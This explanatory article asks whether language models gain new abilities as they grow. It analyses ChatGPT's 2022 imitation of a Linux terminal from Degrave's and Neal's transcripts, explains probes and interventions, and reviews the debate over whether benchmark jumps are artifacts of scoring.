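# Can a language model trained to predict text learn new abilities as it grows? The Linux terminal and other test cases

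## The question and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and they write software, answer questions and translate, although their training begins with only this prediction task. Researchers have argued for years about what a model can learn from it. In December 2022, a user told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal (the text window in which people type commands to a computer running Linux), and it answered many commands as a real machine would. Do larger models have such skills where smaller ones had none? Does the skill rest on some internal record of files and programs, or on patterns in text? Understanding either question requires some idea of what a model computes.

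### What a language model computes

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts twenty-seven tokens in a twelve-word German sentence. Because tokens can be pieces of words, a model can read and produce a word that nobody has written before.

The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In a textbook example with a vocabulary of four words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because the draw is partly random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and even a good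 transcript shows only one of them.

During training the correct answer is simply the token that comes next in the document. The loss measures how far off the prediction was: Jurafsky and Martin define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. With natural logarithms and the probabilities above:

Correct token "all": loss = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82  
Correct token "that": loss = −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53

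A token to which the model had given a probability of one in a thousand would have a loss of 6.9. Training averages these losses over a batch of text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns any input into a prediction. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares them to dials on a very big machine, which start at random settings and are never set by hand. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

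The model first converts each token of the incoming text into a long list of numbers. Each layer then recalculates all the lists, and the model computes the final probabilities from the result. Layers do part of this work through attention, an operation that lets the list for one token take in information from the lists for others. In an example from Sanderson and Sun, the list for "bank" changes when "river" is nearby and comes to encode a riverbank. In models that write from left to right, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, and the attention pattern records which ones it uses. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular text are the model's activations.

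A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations are computed anew for every text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations. So if a user creates a file halfway through a session with an imitation terminal, any information the model has about that file must be in the transcript or in activations computed from it.

Everything so far describes pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict the next token of a large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its pretrained version might respond to "What is the capital of France?" by adding "(2 points)", since such a question is likely to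 come from an exam paper. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training, on instructions paired with good responses, on judgments about which of two responses is better, and on problems whose answers a program can check. The last two methods use rewards, so CSET considers it inaccurate to describe the resulting chatbots as simply predicting the most likely next word. ChatGPT went through both stages. Its knowledge of what Linux prints presumably came mostly from pretraining, and its readiness to act as a terminal on request from post-training.

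### Absence, suddenness and mechanism

Researchers usually call an ability that appears as a model grows "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", while other authors reserve it for sudden jumps or for a reorganisation inside the network. These definitions raise three separate questions: whether smaller models lacked the ability, whether it arrived suddenly, and what inside the model produces it.

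Scale covers a model's number of parameters and the data and computation used to train it, and these tend to rise together. Jurafsky and Martin report that the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens for a given amount of computation C both grow roughly as the square root of C. Four times the computation thus goes with about twice the parameters and twice the text, so a comparison of a small model with a large one is usually also a comparison of two amounts of training text. It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a failure may reflect the test. CSET observes that evaluations can generally show the presence of a capability but not its absence. For example, asking existing models to "think step by step", a trick that researchers found only later, made them much better at mathematics without any further training. Similarly, GPT-3 may well have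 been able to answer "Paris" when it responded to a question with "(2 points)".

Whether an ability appears suddenly depends on the shape of the curve that plots performance against model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), includes results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. But these results don't show what happens between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and a score that gives no credit for getting two digits out of three right will hide much of the improvement along the way. A skill can be absent at one stage and present at a later one without any jump in between, as in CSET's example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five.

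We also can't tell from the percentages how the largest model adds. It might have learned to carry digits, or memorized the sums for enough of the 810,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers to answer by recalling the same sum or a similar one. On these grounds, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that performance alone can never establish emergence, and they ask for evidence of new, compressed representations inside the network. They add that emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt.

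Researchers can also know part of the mechanism while the other two questions remain open. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They found that part of the network had become extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although nobody had trained it to do so. This finding concerns the inside of one model, so it doesn't show whether a smaller network would have lacked the ability, or whether the ability would have appeared abruptly as networks grew.

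### Two explanations of the same transcript

Suppose a language model is imitating a Linux terminal and a user types `echo "violet anvils hum at 41" > notes.txt`, which on a real machine stores the phrase in a file called notes.txt. A few commands later, the user types `cat notes.txt`, which prints the file. The phrase is nonsense made up for the test, so the answer can't come from a document in the training data.

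One explanation is that the model relies on surface statistics, meaning patterns in which tokens follow which. It can use these patterns without representing what the text describes. The purest example is an n-gram model, which counts how often words occur in various orders. Such a model has no count for violet anvils, so after `cat notes.txt` it would print something typical of people's notes, perhaps a shopping list. A reader who had not seen the earlier command would find nothing wrong with the output.

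The rival explanation is that the model has an internal representation of the file, meaning a pattern in its activations that carries information about the contents of notes.txt. If the model also updates this pattern as commands come in and uses it to predict what the terminal will print, the pattern is part of a world model. If this explanation is right, the model should reproduce the phrase word for word, and its answer should stay correct after the user renames the file or writes something else into it.

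Surface statistics can involve more than a table of counts. A model might learn a rule for copying: when `cat` and a file name appear, find the last place where that name stood beside quoted text, and repeat the text. A suitable attention pattern could do this, and it would return the violet anvils without representing a file. The two explanations make different predictions only when the text gives no such easy cue. Suppose the user copies `notes.txt` to `b.txt`, overwrites `notes.txt` with a second phrase, and then prints `b.txt`. The right answer is the first phrase, but no quoted text ever appeared beside the name `b.txt`. The copying rule fails here unless it has an extra clause for copied files, and it would need another for deleted ones. With enough clauses, such a rule begins to amount to keeping track of files, so the distinction between the two explanations is less sharp than the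 debate over them suggests.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) rejects the argument, made by some critics, that a system trained only on strings of text can represent only strings. People learn language from sound, and no one concludes that they can represent only acoustic patterns. Whether a given model has learned more than string patterns is still an empirical question, and the answer may not be the same for everything the model does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with a collection of heuristics. A model could then track which files exist but use heuristics to produce plausible sizes for them.

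### Outputs, probes and interventions

We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from a correct or plausible output alone, because quite different processes can produce it. Li and colleagues point out that it would be easy to write a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program would be perfectly accurate, but it would seem odd to say it has a model of the game.

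Kenneth Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates the difficulty with a parable. A crow outside a window can hear two people calling out their moves in the board game Othello, but it cannot see the board. After many visits it starts to call out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. A listener cannot tell from the calls alone whether the crow has learned which calls tend to follow which or is keeping track of the game. Then one player finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other player secretly rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. Each stage of the story has a counterpart in research on language models.

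Listening to the crow corresponds to testing the model's behaviour on new inputs. If the file contents are invented, the model can't simply recall them, and if the files go through long chains of renaming and overwriting, it is unlikely to succeed by simple copying. But a model that succeeds could still be using a more elaborate rule over the text, and a failure may mean only that the model's representation is incomplete.

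Finding the seeds corresponds to training a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's activations. For the terminal, a researcher would record activations at many points in many sessions, label each point with the truth (does notes.txt exist at this moment?), train the classifier on some of the sessions and test it on the rest. A high score can show that the information is there to extract, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that the meaning of a probe accuracy of, say, 87.8 depends on what it is compared with. A probe can read a surprising amount from the activations of a network with random parameters, and a powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One remedy for memorisation is to scramble the labels, train the same kind of probe again and subtract its score, since success on scrambled labels can only come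 from memorising.

If a terminal transcript contains the words "violet anvils hum at 41", it is no surprise that activations computed from it contain them too. Li and colleagues therefore set stricter conditions. They describe the network as two steps, from the input X to activations Z and from Z to the output Y, and let g be a simple function, such as a linear one, that computes the state of the world from Z. They call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same state directly from X. They call it "emergent", which here does not mean sudden, only if no equally simple function can compute the state from Y. By this standard, the contents of a newly written file are a poor target for a probe. Whether a file still exists after several moves and deletions is a better target, because the transcript does not state the answer directly.

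Rearranging the seeds corresponds to an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The 2017 network for product reviews had a single unit whose activation followed the sentiment of the text. When the OpenAI researchers fixed the unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. In a terminal, a researcher might change the activations so that they represent a deleted file as present, then check whether the next directory listing includes it. If it does, the representation helps cause that output, though other mechanisms may also contribute and the result may not hold for other commands. Information that a probe can read does not always pass this test. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers erased grammatical information from a model's activations.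 A probe had read this information with high accuracy, but erasing it did not necessarily make the model's word predictions much worse.

Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations. OpenAI has never released ChatGPT's parameters, so outsiders who want to explain the December 2022 session can study only the model's outputs.

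## ChatGPT as a Linux terminal, December 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. On Saturday 3 December, Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave it a prompt that began "I want you to act as a Linux terminal." He told it to reply only with the terminal's output, without explanations, and to read anything in curly brackets as a remark in English. Degrave had heard of the trick from Frederic Besse and posted the results on his blog. Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022) found that the prompt still worked the following Monday.

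### Degrave's session

At the start of the session, ChatGPT listed a bare home directory. Degrave had it create a file of jokes there, and when he printed the file, ChatGPT returned the jokes. He wrote that ChatGPT seemed to understand how file systems work, and that it understood Linux machines to be stateful (what a command prints can depend on the commands before it). But ChatGPT may have only copied the jokes from earlier in the transcript. *ChatGPT Clone*, a page of LangChain's software documentation, replays Degrave's commands on another OpenAI model, which writes out each joke as it creates the file. ChatGPT may have done the same.

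Degrave then entered a one-line Python program that multiplies six by five and adds three. ChatGPT gave 33, which is correct. Degrave followed this with another one-line program, to list the first ten prime numbers.

The program, as preserved on LangChain's page, divides every number from 2 to 59,048 by each smaller number, starting from 2, until a division leaves no remainder or there are no smaller numbers left to try. It keeps the first ten primes only after it has tested the whole range. This takes well over a hundred million divisions, which Degrave's own machine needed 30 seconds to do. ChatGPT printed the correct answer in about 10 seconds, so he remarked that this virtual machine was already faster than his laptop for some applications.

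The speed is good evidence that ChatGPT was not running the program. It only had to produce a few dozen tokens of one of the most familiar number sequences in print, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. ChatGPT did need to recognise from a short, uncommented line of code that the program computes primes and stops at ten, which is a real skill but a different one from executing code. A small change at the end of the line would have made the program print the last ten primes in the range instead. A real machine would take just as long to produce that list, but few documents contain it.

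Degrave next used Docker, a tool that runs a program in its own isolated copy of an operating system. He entered commands to write a script that prints "Hello from Docker", build a container around it and start it, and ChatGPT printed the greeting. In LangChain's copy, the script is missing its closing quotation mark. A real shell rejects this as a syntax error, but the model still printed the greeting.

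The imaginary machine also had an internet connection. Degrave used it to ping the BBC's website, then to check GitHub, a site that hosts software, for the latest version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. ChatGPT gave 1.12.1, which PyTorch's developers had released on 5 August 2022, although Degrave understood ChatGPT's training data to end in September 2021. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI gave the same cutoff, describing GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

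Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) attributed the number to the model's having been trained in the summer. But according to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022), the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training in early 2022, months before version 1.12.1 existed. The number may have come from post-training, which happened later, or it may have been a guess. PyTorch had reached 1.9 by September 2021, and extending the sequence by a year would give a number close to 1.12. ChatGPT probably had some indication that time had passed, since in another user's session on 4 December it stamped files with the correct date. In any case, it did not consult GitHub, where the latest version by then was 1.13.0.

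LangChain's replay gave 1.8.1 for the same request. Two commands earlier, the model in the replay had printed a status report for an Nvidia graphics card, dated 15 May 2021. (ChatGPT had told Degrave there was no such card.) Version 1.8.1 was the latest on that date. The model may have been keeping an imaginary world consistent, or it may have drawn on two pieces of text written within the same few months. The replay's ping output supports the second explanation, because its layout matches a Mac's rather than Linux's.

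Degrave finished by directing the imaginary machine to OpenAI's website. ChatGPT produced a chatbot there named Assistant, which could explain what artificial intelligence is, and Degrave asked that chatbot to act as a Linux terminal too. In LangChain's replay, the terminal inside the terminal printed its working directory as `/current/working/directory`, a placeholder of the kind found in tutorials.

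### Neal's transcript against a real shell

One reader of Degrave's post thought such a session was nearly impossible unless a real machine was producing the output or Degrave had heavily selected the results, and asked whether anyone could confirm it. Radford Neal, a statistician, replied with the text of a long session he had run on 4 December, including the mistakes. Most of his commands were small and made up on the spot, so anyone who knows the shell can check the answers.

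The session began with several errors. ChatGPT gave the current directory as /home/user, but then listed its contents as bin, dev, etc and other directories that belong at the top of the file system. It reported that /home did not exist, although it had just placed the user inside it. One error message used the wording of zsh, although Neal had asked for bash, a different shell. The command `yes` returned an error about a missing operand, whereas on a real machine it prints the letter y repeatedly until someone stops it.

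The session went better after Neal typed `sudo bash` to work as administrator. He stored "hi there" in a file, and ChatGPT printed the text when asked. When he named the file three times in one command, ChatGPT correctly printed the text three times. For `wc`, which counts lines, words and bytes, it gave 1, 2 and 10. The first two numbers are right, but the file has nine bytes, eight for the characters and one for the line break. Neal then stored "5+7" in a second file and asked for both files once, but ChatGPT printed the pair three times.

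The session also contains many short calculations. In `seq 7 22 | grep 1`, for example, the first command lists the numbers from 7 to 22 and the second keeps those that contain the digit 1. There are eleven, and ChatGPT printed three.

| What Neal asked for | ChatGPT printed | A real shell prints |
|---|---|---|
| The value of 5+7, read from a file | 5+7, then 12 | 12 |
| The same value in base 5 | 12, then 32 | 22 |
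| A calendar, no month given | Instructions for using the command | This month's calendar |
| Numbers from 7 to 22 containing a 1 | 11, 17, 21 | 10 to 19, then 21 |
| The single line "a x b i", with lines sorted | a, b, i, x on separate lines | a x b i |
| Lines, words and bytes in "cde" | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Lines, words and bytes in "Ho Ho" | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| A count down from 6 that skips one number | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 3 |

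The last row is a `while` loop that starts with x at 6 and y at 1. Each pass prints x unless y is 0, then lowers both by one, and the loop repeats as long as x is above 2. The correct output is 6, 4, 3, because y is 0 on the second pass, when x is 5. ChatGPT left out the first number instead of the second, printing 5, 4, 3. It made the same mistake when Neal started x at 7, printing 6, 5, 4, 3 instead of 7, 5, 4, 3.

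For his most impressive result, Neal took a C program that prints "ho ho", passed its text through `tr h g`, which replaces every h with a g, then compiled and ran the result. ChatGPT printed "go go", words that had not appeared earlier in the session. But on a real machine, the compiler would have printed warnings about the program's missing declarations, and bash in its usual configuration would not have found `a.out` without `./` in front of it.

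He then built two versions of the program in two directories. As intended, the one in `flub` printed "go go" and the one in `glik` printed "Ho Ho". More than a dozen commands later, he moved everything in `flub` to a directory called `xbb`. ChatGPT then correctly reported that `flub/z` did not exist and that running `xbb/z` printed "go go".

In between, Neal copied the first 15 bytes of the source file into a new file, `w.c`, and added a new ending. Those bytes, `main(){printf("`, stop just before the words to be printed, so the new program should have printed only "veeeeely", but ChatGPT printed "go veeeeely". Even the full source file contained no "go" at that point, because Neal had overwritten it with the "Ho Ho" version. The stray word also appeared when he displayed `w.c`.

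Near the end, he put the letters A, X, T and H into files called a, b, c and d. When he asked ChatGPT to print all four and sort the lines, it correctly gave A, H, T, X. When he changed the order and repeated some files (`cat a a c b d d`), it printed AA, CT, B, HD, HD instead of A, A, T, X, H, H. For `cat a b b c c d | sort`, it printed the file names in capitals (A, B, B, C, C, D) instead of the sorted contents (A, H, T, T, X, X).

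### What the answers say about the mechanism

At the time, people explained such sessions in roughly three ways. Most of the press explained them as recall. Ars Technica attributed the skill to manual pages, forum posts and logged shell sessions in the training data, and Maddison gave much the same account in *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*. If recall of common text fully explains the skill, ChatGPT should do well when the correct output is common, and its errors should also resemble common text.

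Many of the errors Neal reported match patterns that are common in text about Linux commands. ChatGPT responded to `yes` with a complaint about a missing operand, which many other commands print when typed alone. Examples of `sort` usually end with items in alphabetical order, and ChatGPT alphabetized "a x b i" even though `sort` orders lines and this was a single line. The calendar command is the clearest case, because ChatGPT printed the manual's rule that the current month is assumed if none is given, and broke that rule in the same answer.

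Recall can't explain "go go" or any other answer that depends on files Neal had just made up. The copying rule described earlier, which repeats the text that last appeared beside a file's name, explains the simplest of these answers, such as "hi there". It also explains some failures. The pair of files appeared three times shortly after an output that repeated a line three times, and "go" appeared in `w.c` after the session had printed "go go" twice.

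Such a rule has more trouble with the moved program, because no output had ever appeared beside the name `xbb/z` and the session contained two candidates, "go go" and "Ho Ho". A model that tracks files would get this right, and so would a two-step rule that first finds that `xbb` received the contents of `flub` and then finds what `flub/z` printed. For the `tr` result, ChatGPT must have computed the new text, because there was nothing to copy, but it could have done so when Neal ran the program, by going back to the command that created the file. Neither result requires ChatGPT to have kept an up-to-date record of the files between commands.

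The directory listings suggest that ChatGPT kept no complete record of the files. Neal worked mainly in /tmp. When he first listed it, ChatGPT showed eight items, including three directories he had made one command earlier, but left out x and y, the first two files of the session. He then created a, b, c and d, and ChatGPT printed their contents correctly. The next listing should have contained fourteen items but showed the same eight. After he created one more file, `xx`, the listing showed those eight and `xx`. Each later listing thus repeated the previous one and added at most the latest change. ChatGPT could find a file when a command named it, even if it left that file out of the listings, as one would expect of a model that looks things up in the transcript as they come up.

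Still, its errors with those files were not random. In "CT" and "HD", the T belongs to file c and the H to file d, so ChatGPT had matched the contents to the right names but printed both together. A model with no information about the contents could have put T with c only by chance. File a happened to contain the capital of its own name, which may have suggested a pattern that the other three files did not follow.

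Other failures are little evidence of how well the model keeps track of files. A model could hold the exact text of a file and still miscount its bytes, because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. ChatGPT's detailed listings also gave wrong sizes, showing 2 bytes for a file that should have had 3, and 15 for a compiled program, which takes up thousands on a real machine. Loops are hard for a different reason, because the model has to keep track of changing values through several steps before it prints anything.

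A commenter in the discussion with Neal proposed the second explanation, that ChatGPT was role-playing a virtual machine, like a friend who agrees to play the part but takes no notes on which files exist. This fits the incomplete listings well but explains little about the mechanism, because ChatGPT did have a record to work from. Ars Technica and Maddison both point out that the whole conversation so far goes back into the model with each new command. A closer comparison would be a friend who has a full log of the game and has to work out the current state from it every time.

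Neal leaned towards the third explanation, that ChatGPT was tracking files. It could already track the values of variables in code, "a bit unreliably", so he was not too surprised that it could do the same for the contents of files. He also thought it might have learned obscure commands by training on enough posts from programming forums, or because OpenAI had trained it specifically for this task.

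More than one of these explanations can apply to the same output. Another user asked ChatGPT to decode a unique string in base64, a scheme that rewrites data in a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. Because the string was new, ChatGPT had to work out the answer, and it did, but it also tried to correct spelling mistakes that the user had included on purpose. The same line of output reflected both computation on new input and a preference for likely text, and much of Neal's transcript seems to combine the two in the same way.

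### From curiosity to example of emergence

The first commentators treated the terminal as an impressive illusion. *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), a blog post of 4 December, described with amazement a file system that ChatGPT made up on request and that, by most definitions, never existed. Willison (2022) praised the "surprisingly realistic results" and described ChatGPT's answers from the imaginary OpenAI website as hallucinated. An Ars Technica reporter connected the terminal to an imaginary text adventure and fought a troll there, and ChatGPT kept track of the hit points until the troll died.

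In March 2023, Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* included ChatGPT's imitation of a Linux terminal among the abilities that users had begun to report as models grew to hundreds of billions of parameters. The article repeated that ChatGPT finished computing the primes faster than the same code on a real Linux machine, and called this remarkable. It added that researchers had no reason to expect a model built to predict text to imitate a terminal convincingly.

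Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave Quanta Magazine two possible explanations for emergence in general. Larger models may learn something "fundamentally new and different", or they may learn heuristics that models with fewer parameters or poorer data can't. Pavlick said that nobody could tell which was happening without a better understanding of how the models work inside. Both explanations assume a difference between small and large models, but Quanta Magazine didn't report a smaller system failing at the terminal task.

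### One chatbot, and no smaller ones

ChatGPT was a poor system for settling the question because OpenAI had post-trained it. According to OpenAI's announcement, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used the conversations and rankings to turn a GPT-3.5 model into ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether any of the conversations involved terminals, so Neal's suspicion of special training is neither confirmed nor ruled out. The announcement also doesn't include the number of parameters, so the session can't be matched to a model size.

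The choice of examples also matters, because Degrave published ones that worked. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. Users noticed this with the terminal, and one who tried Degrave's commands could not get the imaginary internet connection to work at all. Neal's transcript is much better evidence because it includes the failures, but it covers only one session with one system.

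Testing whether smaller models lacked the ability would require giving the same sessions to models that differ only in scale and comparing their answers with a real shell's. A researcher could have done this at the time by running Neal's commands through all four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

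The closest substitutes come from work on honeypots, decoy computers that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Malhotra (2025), in *LLMHoney*, tested 13 models on 138 Linux commands and found that the smaller ones often gave wrong or out-of-character answers. But the models came from different developers, and size predicts their scores poorly. On one measure of similarity to the real output, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.079 and one with 0.36 billion scored 0.130. *SBASH* (2025) also reports that larger models were more accurate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats Malhotra's finding and so adds no independent evidence. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, used a more controlled design, training five models of about 60 to 600 million parameters on the same million shell examples.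 But those models differ in architecture and earlier training, and because they were all trained specifically to imitate a shell, comparing them cannot show at what size, if any, a general language model learns to do so without that training.

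## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores as models grow

By 2022, researchers had compared models of several sizes on many tasks other than the terminal. Wei and colleagues gathered results mainly from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The models in a family have broadly similar designs but differ in size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using about 300 billion tokens for each, so the larger GPT-3 models were not trained on more text.

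### Scores that stay at chance, then rise

Most of these tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt, adds a new question and reads the model's continuation. Wei and colleagues add to their basic definition of emergence that performance stays near random up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

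One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family (175, 280 and 70 billion parameters, respectively) did much better.

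Such rises were hard to foresee. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when the prompt contained one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

As with three-digit addition, some of the abruptness may come from gaps between the model sizes that developers trained. The MMLU curve for Gopher has no points between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the curve for Chinchilla has none between 7.1 billion and 70 billion. Each point also represents a single training run, and another run from a different random start might have scored differently. The size needed to beat chance on a task differs between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks,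 PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

### When every token has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. By emergent abilities they mean sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs as it grows. They start from scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size. Let S be the number of parameters, N the number of tokens in the correct answer, and c and α constants, with α below zero:

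Loss per token: L = (S/c)^α  
Chance that one token is right: p = e^(−L)  
Chance that all N tokens are right: p^N  
Expected number of wrong tokens: N(1 − p)

The second line reverses the definition of the loss as a negative logarithm. The third assumes an error at one position does not affect the chance of an error at another. Exact match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, follows the third line, while a score that counts wrong tokens follows the fourth.

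| Chance that each token is right | 20-token answer perfect | 200-token answer perfect | Wrong tokens expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in a million | Practically never | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | Less than 1 in a billion | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Suppose a model's accuracy per token rises from 90% to 99% as it grows. It now makes a tenth as many errors in answers of any length. Its share of perfect 20-token answers rises from 12% to 82%, which looks like a new skill on a chart. Its share of perfect 200-token answers reaches only 13%, and the error rate must fall tenfold again to bring that share to 82%.

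On a terminal, the reply to `pwd`, which prints the current directory, may take four tokens, and a detailed listing of a dozen files may take 200. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.99 would answer `pwd` correctly 96% of the time and produce a perfect listing 13% of the time. If someone scored only exact matches as the model grew, it would seem to learn `pwd` early and detailed listings much later, even though its error rate per token had fallen steadily.

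Real terminal output does not fit the assumption of independent errors well. The column of file permissions is nearly the same in every listing, so most of the risk of error is in a few tokens, such as file sizes. One mistake can also lead to others, as when ChatGPT kept leaving the same files out of its listings for Neal. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and claim only that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

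### Re-scored sums and manufactured jumps

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the jumps come from how answers are scored. The four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, scores for answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. When the same outputs were re-scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

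They also generated more test questions, because a short test cannot measure very low accuracy. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. With the larger test, every model did better than chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^N predicts.

The formula also fits the three-digit addition scores given earlier, which were 1%, 8% and 80% for GPT-3 models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the score equals p^N and the loss follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the score should follow a power law too. From the first model to the second, size grows by a factor of 1.9 and the negative logarithm shrinks by a factor of 1.8. From the second to the third, the factors are 13.5 and 11.3. A smooth curve with an exponent of about −0.9 fits both steps, and on that curve a model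 with 50 billion parameters would score about 49%. Three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable constants, but no sudden change is needed to explain them.

Other developers had not released their models, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They used a measure that divides the total change in a score by the typical change from one model size to the next, which gives a high value when most of the improvement comes in one step. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability.

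The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since common metrics will appear often in any list. Whatever that share is, a few jumps would appear by luck, as the same paper warns, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps produced deliberately in image models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every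 image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

The derivation does not cover greedy decoding, because p is the chance of drawing the correct token at random. Many programs use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a correct token with a probability of 0.28 is chosen whenever every other token is less probable. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often the correct token ranks first. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this share also fell as a power of model size. Raising the share to the power N gives the same S-shaped curve, so smooth improvement on each token can produce a sudden jump in the score under greedy decoding too.

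But Yue and colleagues define success as predicting N tokens in a row correctly, which is narrower than solving a task. They also found a model-size exponent of less than 0.1 for the top-ranked token, far below the roughly 0.9 that fits the addition scores. A tenfold fall in the negative logarithm takes ten billion times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.1, but only about 13 times as many with 0.9. Errors on sums evidently fell much faster with size than errors on text in general. The p^N argument explains how a steep improvement becomes a jump, but not why addition improved so steeply.

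### Gradual progress and missing abilities

The objection is about how an ability appears, and it doesn't show that small models already have it. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect 20-token answer about once in a million attempts. Its per-token error rate may lie on the same smooth curve as a larger model's, but in practice the small model can't do the task and the large one can. The ability is then emergent in Wei and colleagues' basic sense, even if progress was gradual. The smallest GPT-3 models did slightly better than chance at sums, which complicates this a little because someone still has to decide how many correct answers count as being able to add.

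Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim. It states that language models may still have emergent abilities, but that some of those reported earlier appear to be mirages.

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to hurdling. As an athlete trains, the height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply at some point. Both measurements are correct, and the second matters more if there is a hurdle in the way. Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed. Often nobody knows how to break such a task into simpler parts before a model has solved it, so researchers may be able to predict the next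 model's loss precisely but not which new tasks it will solve.

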